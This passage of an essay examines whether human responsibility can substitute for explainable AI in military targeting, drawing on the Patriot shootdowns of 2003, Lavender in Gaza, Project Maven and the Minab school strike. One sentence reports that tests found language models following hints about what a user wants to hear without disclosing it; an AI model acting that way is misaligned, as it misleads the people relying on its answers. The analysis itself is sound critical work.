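Wood argues that soldiers can use a system responsibly without explanations. For a simple weapon, such as a missile that homes in on radar, a soldier needs to know when it works and when it doesn't, but not how to repair it. If a more advanced weapon flies out of contact, an explanation produced during the attack can't help because nobody can read it. Wood thinks explanations given in advance would fail too. Nobody knows what angles, light and temperatures the weapon will meet, so a full list of the relevant factors would be too long to use, and a short list might omit the one that mattered.

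When a person does review each output, Wood expects some explanations to do harm. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a heat map of a program's evidence that a picture contains a Siberian husky looks nearly identical to one of its evidence that the same picture contains a flute. An operator who has seen a system perform well may start to treat such displays as reasons to strike. Commanders may also assume that anyone who can read the explanations can run the system, and officials may treat explainability as a formality.

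Much of this fits the experiments described earlier, in which explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more often. But Wood dismisses advance explanations too quickly. In the earlier example of a model that recognises tanks by their tracks in the sand, engineers who learn this from an explanation can tell the commander not to use the model on roads. The operator never sees the explanation, so Wood is right that engineers are its main users. Yet the commander doesn't need to see it himself partly because the engineers have, and his judgment about where to send the system depends on what they learned.

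Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false alarms, even if this means missing more targets. On a quiet road, the system in the earlier example would not meet that condition, because most of its alerts were false.

His main historical case is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system was understandable, and Wood blames the disaster on poor teamwork between crew and machine, including overconfidence in the system. Kahn and colleagues argue that the crew had too little confidence in it, but both accounts support Wood's point that people can misuse a system that engineers understand well.

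### The operator as a dog handler

Wood emphasises familiarity instead of explanation, using the combat assault dog as his model. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but after long training together she can tell when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might know more about why dogs attack but be worse at predicting when this one will. Wood counts six kinds of sniffing in his own Labrador, Buddy. Buddy sniffs faster and more frantically than usual when he knows there is food nearby, but a stranger told this would still have to ask how he usually sniffs.

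Wood's later paper, *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a handler role for AI systems, modeled on that of a dog's handler. Handlers would help train the system and try to trick it into failing, so that they learn its limits firsthand. Officers could order them to carry out a task with it, but the handlers would have to halt a strike that put civilians at too much risk. After a mission, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. A dog's handler is responsible for its mistakes because deciding when to take off the muzzle is part of the job, and under this proposal an AI system's handler would be responsible for the system in the same way.

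The proposal is better than just naming a responsible person, because it gives the handler knowledge and authority along with responsibility. An Accountable Officer under Australian policy, by contrast, may never have watched the system work.

The comparison with dogs is weakest on scale. As *AI, Trust, and Teaming* acknowledges, a network can spread one system's mistake across many weapons, and a machine's mistake is more likely than a dog's to indicate a wider fault. Wood concludes that handlers must supervise machines more closely than dogs. But scale also makes a model's faults harder for each handler to notice. A dog's handler can see most of what the dog gets wrong. Suppose instead that fifty operators use the same model, and each comes across one pickup loaded with irrigation pipes a month. If the model mistakes the pipes for mortar tubes, the force could make fifty mistakes that month,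 while each operator sees only one, which looks like a fluke. To find the fault, someone would have to collect the operators' reports and notice that the trucks were all carrying irrigation pipes.

A handler can often see that a dog is frightened or overexcited before it does anything wrong. Wood notes that machines make mistakes for reasons such as programming errors, jamming or poisoned training data, not out of fear. A label that results from poisoned data looks like any other. Wood also concedes in a footnote that familiarity may produce trust without accurate predictions, and that handlers need some technical knowledge as well.

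Soldiers can also become too attached to a machine. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* repeats a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with a program rather than a vehicle, so that they keep a familiar partner if the vehicle is lost.

Defenders could treat the handler as a standard without claiming that every system meets it. A ground robot that stays with one team for years might qualify, but a targeting model that hundreds of analysts share and that its supplier replaces every month probably would not. The comparison would then give no reason to think that any of those analysts could fairly answer for the model as a handler would.

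### Judgment as a limited supply

Wood and Rebera argue that using an opaque system well takes a person with practical judgment, which comes from character and experience and cannot be reduced to rules. One of their examples is the "naked soldier", an enemy who is a lawful target but happens to be bathing or enjoying the sun. A targeting system might correctly identify him as a combatant but miss what would make a person hesitate to kill him.

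They treat judgment as a limited supply that fatigue, stress and overload use up and that rest restores. Their default is not to use an opaque system. A commander should consider one only if she would otherwise run out of judgment for the decisions ahead, and only after looking for a more predictable system or a subordinate who could help. If she doesn't know what mistakes the system might make or how serious they could be, she should not use it. If she knows a little, she should restrict it to a small area and a short time. Her superiors should take the decision away from her if she lacks the judgment to make it.

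In their main example, an enemy is mobilising, and a commander can cope with the threats she already faces but not a second front. She could have an opaque system sort surveillance data, let it launch interceptors when certain triggers are met, or hand it the whole targeting process, but only for incoming missiles and drones.

This is stricter than any of the defence policies discussed earlier, because it makes the opaque system a last resort. But the commander then turns to the system when she has little judgment left to supervise it. Wood and Rebera imagine judgment as a meter running from 100 to 0, and say that anyone who has delegated a task should finish the day very near 0, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. The rule discourages lazy delegation but leaves almost no margin. A commander who slightly underestimates how hard the day will be runs out of judgment while the system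 is still producing alerts. Checking those alerts also uses judgment, so the more carefully she reviews them, the less she saves by delegating.

Letting human responsibility stand in for explanation works best when the commander can make most of the judgments beforehand. She can decide in advance that the system may fire at objects approaching the base at the speed of a missile, because few harmless things do that. But she can't judge whether a truck is hostile until it appears.

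Opacity may also damage the human judgment meant to make up for it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) asks whether the conditions for responsible judgment can survive when people delegate critical functions to opaque algorithms. Chateigner proposes several safeguards, including named accountable people, audits with tests kept secret from developers, and stricter thresholds for some deployments. In an analysis of eight cases between 1988 and 2025, each safeguard addressed a documented kind of failure, but none was enough alone.

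Wood and Rebera would probably accept that last point. They describe judgment as one slice in the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every layer has holes and accidents happen when the holes line up. They add that explanations can help commanders decide what limits to set. Their paper therefore supports using judgment alongside technical measures, and they say explicitly that they are not offering an alternative to those measures.

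### Are people any easier to explain?

Another defence of the substitution argument compares the machine with the officer who would otherwise decide. Commanders have always acted on the judgments of people whose minds they could not inspect. Kovite's *I, Black Box* (2019) collects evidence that people cannot reliably inspect their own minds either. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. None mentioned the word pair when explaining their choice, and some said they liked the box. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter then sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. Only 25 per cent noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the woman they had rejected.

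Kovite, a lawyer for the American Red Cross and an Army reservist, applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in September 1983 not to pass on a false warning of an American nuclear attack. Petrov later gave clear reasons: an attack with only five missiles made no sense, the warning system was new, the alert had passed its checks suspiciously fast, and ground radar showed nothing. He also said, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." Kovite suspects that the feeling influenced Petrov's decision more than the reasons did.

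Even if she is right, five missiles made little sense as a first strike and the radar showed nothing. These were good reasons to doubt the warning whether or not they caused Petrov to doubt it, and another officer could have assessed them without knowing anything about his brain. People justify decisions with reasons like these, which an image model does not provide when it labels a truck hostile.

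Other people can also question an officer using concepts they share with him, for example by asking Petrov how many missiles would have convinced him. Engineers can't question an image model this way, but they can change the number of mortar tubes in a picture and see how the label changes. A language model can produce an answer to such a question, but the answer may not predict what the model would do in another case, and the model has no rank or reputation to lose if the answer is wrong.

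Questioning people can also fail. In 2015 US forces mistakenly attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing about 40 civilians. Before the attack, one of the aircrew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. According to Kovite, the person directing them from the ground replied in effect that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. The reply assumed that the crew was looking at the right compound, which was in doubt. Asking for reasons did not prevent the attack, but it gave the crew an argument whose flaw they could in principle have spotted.

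Kovite argues that explainable AI could become more transparent than people, and therefore easier to correct. She does not conclude that armed forces can do without it. Her example is a 2011 attack in Afghanistan, in which US soldiers mistook a group of girls with sickles for armed men preparing a fighting position. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks an algorithm would have weighed longer-term evidence. That is possible, but tests have since found language models following hints about what a user wants to hear without disclosing it, so machines can have a similar weakness.

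The evidence about human minds also creates a problem for the third step of the substitution argument, which relies on people's ability to judge when to trust a system. If they do not know why they trust a particular label, their judgment is another unexplained output, and it would have to be tested to find out how good it is. In the experiments described earlier, even West Point cadets followed an adviser more readily because of a description unrelated to its accuracy.

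### Responsibility accepted in advance

Some writers base responsibility on the decision to activate the system. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who cannot foresee what an autonomous weapon will do still controls it, because he could have chosen not to switch it on. On this view, his control lies entirely in pressing the start button, and that is enough to justify blaming him.

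The argument is right that switching on an unpredictable weapon can itself be wrong. But the button gives the commander much more control over whether the weapon operates than over what it does. Suppose two commanders launch identical weapons after seeing the same test results. One weapon destroys a mortar team, and the other kills three farm workers. Both commanders made the same choice with the same knowledge, so if blame depends on control, they deserve equal blame. They may both deserve blame if the risk was unreasonable. If it was reasonable, neither does, and the commander's control over the launch does not give the farm workers' families anyone to blame.

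Decision-support software also makes it hard to say which act counts as pressing the button. A ministry official may have approved the system a year ago, a commander may have switched it on this morning, and an operator may have accepted forty of its labels since then.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" as a way to make people morally and legally responsible for autonomous weapons ahead of time. The name resembles that of advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide. A useful directive for the truck system would have to be specific. A commander might, for example, authorise strikes only on vehicles with a mounted weapon, on one stretch of road, before six in the morning, and with a matching radio intercept. If the system struck an unarmed truck at noon, investigators would know that the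 strike was outside what the commander had authorised, and could look for the cause among the people who built, tested or configured the system.

A vague directive would achieve much less. A commander can sign a statement accepting responsibility for whatever a system does without learning anything new about it. Similarly, guaranteeing a stranger's loan gives the bank someone to pursue but doesn't make the stranger more likely to repay.

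*Meaningful human command* also describes a view on which people are in meaningful control when they are morally and legally responsible for the decisions they make with an AI. JSP 936 instead derives responsibility from control. A ministry that used both arguments would be reasoning in a circle, since it would hold the commander responsible because he was in control, and count him as in control because he was responsible.

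### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, defines a moral crumple zone as a case in which responsibility falls on a person who had limited control over what an automated system did. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the people who operate automated systems can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

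One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though one report mentioned further down that the plant's design had made it especially hard to control. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and kept the reactor running.

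In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning, which began again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, which Elish does not deny, but she objects that press coverage concentrated on them and neglected the people who had designed the controls and the training. American aviation law encourages this focus by holding the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

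Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated it had delivered no dose. In that case, the blame went to the manufacturer. She suggests this was partly because the facts emerged slowly and partly because the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong.

An operator who approves a false "hostile" label is in much the same position as a Therac technician, because nothing on her screen shows that the label is wrong. But her approval of the strike is logged, which makes her look more like the Air France pilots, who had their hands on the controls. If a force requires an operator to confirm every label but gives her no way to check it, the rule shifts the blame for mistakes to her without making her much more able to prevent them.

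Defenders can reasonably reply that Elish objects to misplaced responsibility, and that the remedy is to place it better. JSP 936 says that the operator is not solely responsible, and Wood's handler may refuse to use the system. If officials assign responsibility according to how much control each person had, the operator need not become a scapegoat.

Investigators can assign responsibility fairly only if they can find out what went wrong. The cause might be mislabelled training images, a dirty lens, or an operator who ignored the approved limits. With an opaque model they may be unable to tell, while the record of the operator's approval is easy to find and understand. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later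 reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. They could shift some attention away from the driver because they could explain what the software had done.

### What blame can prevent

Holding someone responsible after a strike does not help the people it killed. Those who defend relying on human responsibility reply that it also affects decisions beforehand, since an officer who expects to answer for a mistake will take more care. That is plausible, but care can only improve her decisions if she has information she can use to judge the system's output.

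Suppose the operator in the earlier worked example used to act on all 293 alerts and, fearing punishment, now rejects half. If she can't tell the true alerts from the false ones, she will spare about 99 harmless vehicles and let about 47 hostile ones go. Fear of punishment will have made her act less often, but still only 32 per cent of the alerts she acts on will be true.

She may well be right to act less often, given the legal presumption that people are civilians. But responsibility helps more if it makes her look for other evidence, for example by waiting for a matching radio intercept. She can do that only if her superiors give her time and access to the intercepts, so much of the responsibility for preventing mistakes belongs to them.

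### What the people harmed are owed

Most policies on military AI concern what officers owe to their superiors, but the families of the three farm workers may want to understand what happened. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, use the term hermeneutic harm for the pain people suffer, on top of the original injury, when for a long time they cannot make sense of something that happened to them. Their examples include a well-qualified job applicant whom an AI rejects for reasons nobody can give him, and a business owner whose bank explains its refusal of a loan by sending her a huge data file that satisfies its engineers but is useless to her.

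Naming the person responsible can give a victim's family someone to forgive, which even a perfect technical explanation cannot. Rebera and his co-authors quote Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in apartheid South Africa: "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive." But families whose relatives were mistaken for fighters would probably also ask why the mistake was made, and an officer who accepts responsibility without knowing the answer cannot tell them.

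Rebera and colleagues think this kind of harm would persist even if engineers could explain every system, since people may understand an event and still be unable to come to terms with it. They also hold that an account can help someone make sense of an event as long as it is coherent and plausible, and that its truth matters less. That may be correct as psychology, but it cannot be the standard for what a state owes the people it has harmed. A ministry that comforted the families with a convincing story about a sensor fault that never happened would wrong them again.

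A defender of retained responsibility could say that the state owes reasons for its decision and can give them without explaining the model. It could tell the families who approved the strike, what the screen showed, what other evidence the officers looked at and why they thought it was enough. This would be a real answer, and more than the US military gave Barakat after the Barisha strike. It would still be incomplete if the decision had depended heavily on the label. The families would learn that officers trusted the software, but not what about the truck led the software to flag it.

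The political theorist Elke Schwarz makes a broader criticism in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026). She traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return, and argues that it means answering to the people an action affects as human beings, not as data points. In her view, debates about "responsible AI" concentrate on whether systems meet legal and technical requirements, so the phrase can reassure people while conveying little about ethics. She had already warned in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) that ethical thinking was disappearing from armed forces that depend on AI. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, similarly warns against confusing traceability with accountability, or technical compliance with ethical conduct.

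Schwarz identifies a real omission. Even if a ministry names an accountable person for every part of a system, those people may all answer only to other officials. Her contrast between law and ethics is less helpful in the truck case, because the legal duties to verify a target and to resolve doubt in the civilian's favour are among the driver's strongest protections. An officer who followed them would do much of what treating him as a person requires. Schwarz also wants states to ask whether their current actions are likely to make the future more violent. Explaining one strike, or having a person answer for it, would not settle that question, because it concerns how often armed forces will use such systems and for what.

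### Retained responsibility and the four jobs of explanation

Retained responsibility contributes to trust, error-catching, justification and investigation to different degrees.

Human responsibility can help people trust a system as much as it deserves. An officer who will have to answer for a system has a reason to learn its limits, practise with it and ask for its test results, as Wood's handlers would. She would then know roughly how far to trust it on a snowy road or near the front line. But her responsibility gives her no information about the truck in front of her, so it does not show her whether the system has labelled that truck correctly.

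Retained responsibility can also help an operator catch an error, as long as she has other evidence, enough time and the authority to stop. A responsible operator will check an intercept if one is available. If she has only the system's label, she can refuse to act on it, and often should, but she would refuse a correct label for the same reason.

A strike must be justified by facts about its target. Retained human responsibility determines who must give that justification, but it cannot supply the facts. If drone footage shows men loading a mortar into a truck, the commander can justify the strike without explaining the model. If he has only the model's label, accepting responsibility does not justify the strike, however sincere he is, because his promise to answer for it gives no reason to attack the driver.

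Retained responsibility is most useful to investigators. If officials have assigned roles clearly and kept good records, an inquiry can establish who approved the system, who relied on it, what they knew and whether they took reasonable care. It can recommend discipline or compensation, and victims' families can learn whom to hold to account. An explanation of the model would do none of this unless someone had a duty to act on it. But the inquiry would still have to explain the model's output to discover that the model had mistaken irrigation pipes for mortar tubes. Until engineers find that fault, officers will keep receiving the same false alerts, even if the force punishes or replaces those involved.

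## How much control the responsible humans have had in practice

An officer who answers for a strike has real control over it only if she could have stopped it for a good reason. She needs enough time to look at the target, and information about it that the system has not already used. She needs training in how the system fails as well as in how to operate it, and the authority to refuse without first proving it wrong. Her workload also has to leave room for refusing, because an officer with ninety other alerts waiting will soon learn not to pause over one truck.

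These conditions depend on each other. An operator who can see only the label gains little from having an hour to review it, and ten seconds leaves little chance to use a second source. A policy can require human approval without providing any of these conditions. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

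### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, describes in detail what the Patriot crew could see. They were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Their radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

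The Patriot crew checked the computer's classification by sending an IFF query, but they learned little from the lack of a reply because the computer already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The inquiry concluded that a reply on the encrypted channel would have prevented the classification. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that its own crew did not know about.

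The battery could not get the better evidence that existed. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

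The army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. The crew that fired on the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they would have had to wait while what appeared to be a missile came toward them.

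The Patriot was less of a black box than a neural network because people had written its classification criteria. Investigators could read the criteria and see that they were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew saw only the symbol. If the display had also shown that the track matched a generic missile profile and had sent no IFF reply, they might have hesitated, since they would have known that their own query added no new information. But they had a minute to decide, and a working data link would probably have helped them more. The explanation would have been most useful before the war, to whoever chose the criteria.

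During the same war, another Patriot killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the carrier Kitty Hawk, as The Register reported in *Patriot missile* (2004). An AI incident database that reprints the article lists his death as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. Two such errors in one short war suggest a problem beyond one crew's judgment.

The RAF inquiry identified eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the aircraft's IFF and how planners had routed it. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. A separate US Central Command report found that the newly trained operators had acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to FlightGlobal. The British summary blames no individual, which seems fair to the crew, since their training had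 prepared them to make this mistake. But it also does not name the people who set the criteria, wrote the firing doctrine and put the battery into service without its communications equipment.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Common Dreams explains that Israel's Gospel system nominates buildings and its Lavender system marks people. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of how the army used Lavender, based on interviews with anonymous intelligence officers. Abraham reports, in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. It did not require them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. The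 officers knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before strikes, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of a CNN report. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, adds that the military's statement did not deny that Lavender existed.

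The two sides disagree more about how carefully humans made the decisions than about whether humans made them. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has still made a decision, so the military could be right that humans decided every strike even if the officers' account is accurate. However, the 20-second figure is one officer's description of a habit early in the war, not a measured average, and outsiders cannot check how anyone arrived at the 10 per cent figure. If the military released its records of review times and rejected targets, they would settle much of the dispute.

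If the officers are right, the review gave them very little control. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and nine of those ten are men. Checking that each person is male removes one error and leaves nine among the remaining 99. The officer needs to know whether each man belongs to an armed group, and the check provides no evidence of that. Nover relays a Guardian report that the program identified 37,000 potential targets. At an error rate of 10 per cent, 3,700 would have been mistakes, though nobody has published how many of those people the military attacked. An error could also kill people besides the one Lavender had marked. According to The Conversation, another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when marked people returned home, often to their families.

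An explanation beside each name would probably have changed little, because the officers reportedly were not required to read the reasons and had no time to. Explanations could have been more useful to the people who configured Lavender. The system reportedly counted frequent changes of address as suspicious, and the war forced most of Gaza's population to move. If that feature carried much weight, Lavender would have flagged people for fleeing. An analysis of a few hundred cases might have revealed this before anyone relied on the list.

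The published accounts do not identify any officer who was held accountable for a person Lavender wrongly marked. The military's position implies that someone should be, since a human made each decision. But if the officer who approved a name was following an instruction to accept the list, punishing only that officer would create a moral crumple zone, and those who approved the list and the pace of review would escape blame.

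### The arithmetic of review

If a system nominates 100 targets, one person needs about 33 minutes to review them at 20 seconds each, or about 33 hours at 20 minutes each. The table applies the same calculation to the more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran and to Lavender's reported total.

| Nominations | At 20 seconds each | At 2 minutes each | At 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
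| 100 | 33 minutes | 3.3 hours | 33 hours |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 33 hours | 333 hours |
| 37,000 | 206 hours | 1,233 hours | 12,333 hours |

A 20-minute review allows roughly enough time to look at recent footage and ask another analyst a question, but it may be too short for a building that has been on file for years. No law sets 20 minutes as the right length for a review.

An army that receives 100 target nominations a day from Gospel, say, could spend 20 minutes reviewing each one if it wanted to. That would take about 33 hours of work, which five people on eight-hour shifts could do in a day. For 1,000 nominations a day, it would need 42 people. The length of the review therefore depends on how many reviewers a force employs and how many targets its commanders want, as well as on how fast the software works. But a force usually buys such software to save labour, and careful review uses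 up some of the labour saved.

Average review times also obscure the doubtful nominations, which matter most. An officer with an eight-hour shift and 100 nominations has just under five minutes for each. If ten of them are doubtful and each needs an hour of checking, those ten alone would take longer than her shift. She could deal with them quickly if her superiors let her refuse any nomination she doubted. If she has to justify every refusal in writing but no approvals, the workload will push her towards approving.

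### Maven before the Iran war

US forces have used Project Maven's image recognition in operations since at least December 2017, when they introduced it in Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the Airwars investigation, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

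Much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes, but the minimum estimate of civilian deaths per strike also rose, from about 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where a requirement of near certainty before a strike no longer applied. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. These figures can't show that Maven caused any of the deaths, and harm might have risen further without it. Still, they make it hard to argue from the Somali record that the software protected civilians.

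Later figures suggest that human review could improve accuracy. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times. Newer versions are probably better. But reviewers who defer to a system less accurate than they are give up accuracy for speed.

In February 2024, according to Airwars, the US military said publicly for the first time that Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes. Those strikes hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. By then US forces had been using the software for over six years.

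### The school at Minab

Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported nearly all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. On the first day of that war, 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that 157 people were killed, 123 of them children. Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more.

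In March The New York Times (2026) described the preliminary findings of the US military's own inquiry, citing officials and others familiar with them. The inquiry found that the United States had carried out the strike by mistake while attacking a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school building had once been part of the base but had been fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building as military, and officers at Central Command used them to create the target coordinates.

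The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). US officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information. In the mission's view, the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*, Antiwar.com). Recklessness is a lower standard than the near certainty that the ICC generally requires.

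Accounts of what AI contributed have changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) quoted former officers and others blaming the analysts who build target lists, often over decades. The Asser Institute cautioned in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that the attack had not necessarily involved Maven's Claude-powered tools.

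In October Bloomberg published a different account, based on anonymous sources involved in the internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. According to those sources, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards site, Maven then recommended it as one of the first day's targets, and some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. By late October the Pentagon had published nothing to confirm or refute the account.

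These accounts are largely compatible. People failed to correct the record, the software used it to recommend the site, and other people trusted the recommendation. The same kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999, according to the New York Times, the CIA used outdated maps and gave the military the wrong target data, which led to a strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that killed three people. At Minab, Maven may have sped up the process and made the target falsely appear to have been checked. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven reduced work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

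The military had access to information about the school. A search of Iranian business listings turned it up, Albergotti notes, citing Reuters. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. According to that report, investigators found that the analyst's note had been missed and that the relevant systems did not communicate with each other. The military also had more than a day to examine the target. By Albergotti's account, the base would have been a deliberate target, chosen well in advance, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

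Users may also have been warned explicitly. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned users to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, according to Egypt Independent. The workload was heavy, as officials had reportedly added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the preceding weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

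An explanation of how Maven ranked its targets would have helped only if it had included the age of the data. The site's listing as a Revolutionary Guards facility would have seemed a good reason for the recommendation. Adding that the listing was last verified ten years ago would have given staff a reason to stop, and a system can display that date without anyone understanding its neural networks. If CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings of this kind and went ahead, so bad data and pressure from above mattered far more than opacity. More junior staff might still have used the date to object, provided their objections could have held up the strike.

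Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not establish who the person was or what they knew. In March, people briefed on the inquiry could not yet say who had failed to verify the data, a task that many officers in several agencies shared. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 23 October it had neither released them nor announced a release date. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", but without the findings the public cannot tell who is to blame or whether anyone has been disciplined.

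### Safeguards for human review

An independent second source of information is the safeguard that would most clearly have helped in these cases. The Patriot crew's query did not provide one, because the computer had already taken the lack of a reply into account. At Minab, a recent satellite image would have been independent of the old database that contained the error. Officials could therefore require reviewers to record which evidence the system had not used. The evidence that a second source helps is mostly indirect. The RAF inquiry judged that a wider air picture would have helped the Patriot crew, but nobody can rerun the engagement to test that judgment.

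Software can do some of this checking. Albergotti reports that computer vision can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, though it is normally used only after a human reviewer notices something odd. His sources did not know whether anyone had requested such a comparison for Minab. Running it on every fixed target before a war would avoid relying on a tired reviewer to notice a problem first, and would use AI to check the target list as well as add to it.

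Warnings have been tried, but the CNN account suggests that a commander in a hurry can click past them. A stricter design would block a target whose record is older than a set limit until a named officer confirms that someone has checked it again. Commanders would no doubt want an override for emergencies, but the system would at least record who used it and why.

After the Tornado was lost, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every way the IFF could fail. Both would supply missing information before a Patriot crew had to decide within a minute. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations, but its summary contains no figures for judging the results.

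Specialist reviewers can bring knowledge that a targeting team lacks. In 2022 the Pentagon began a civilian-harm programme that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Some of them may have had a stake in it, but Bloomberg's sources also said that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the Minab site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. The school there had painted walls and a sports field, so a specialist looking for schools would have had a good chance of finding it.

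A daily limit on targets would protect the time each review needs. Five reviewers who work eight hours a day and spend 20 minutes on each target can handle 120 targets, so commanders would accept no more than 120 that day. Some lawful targets would have to wait, and an enemy might use the delay. Such a limit suits buildings and planned strikes much better than missile defence, where the attacker sets the pace. There is little public evidence about how such limits perform in war.

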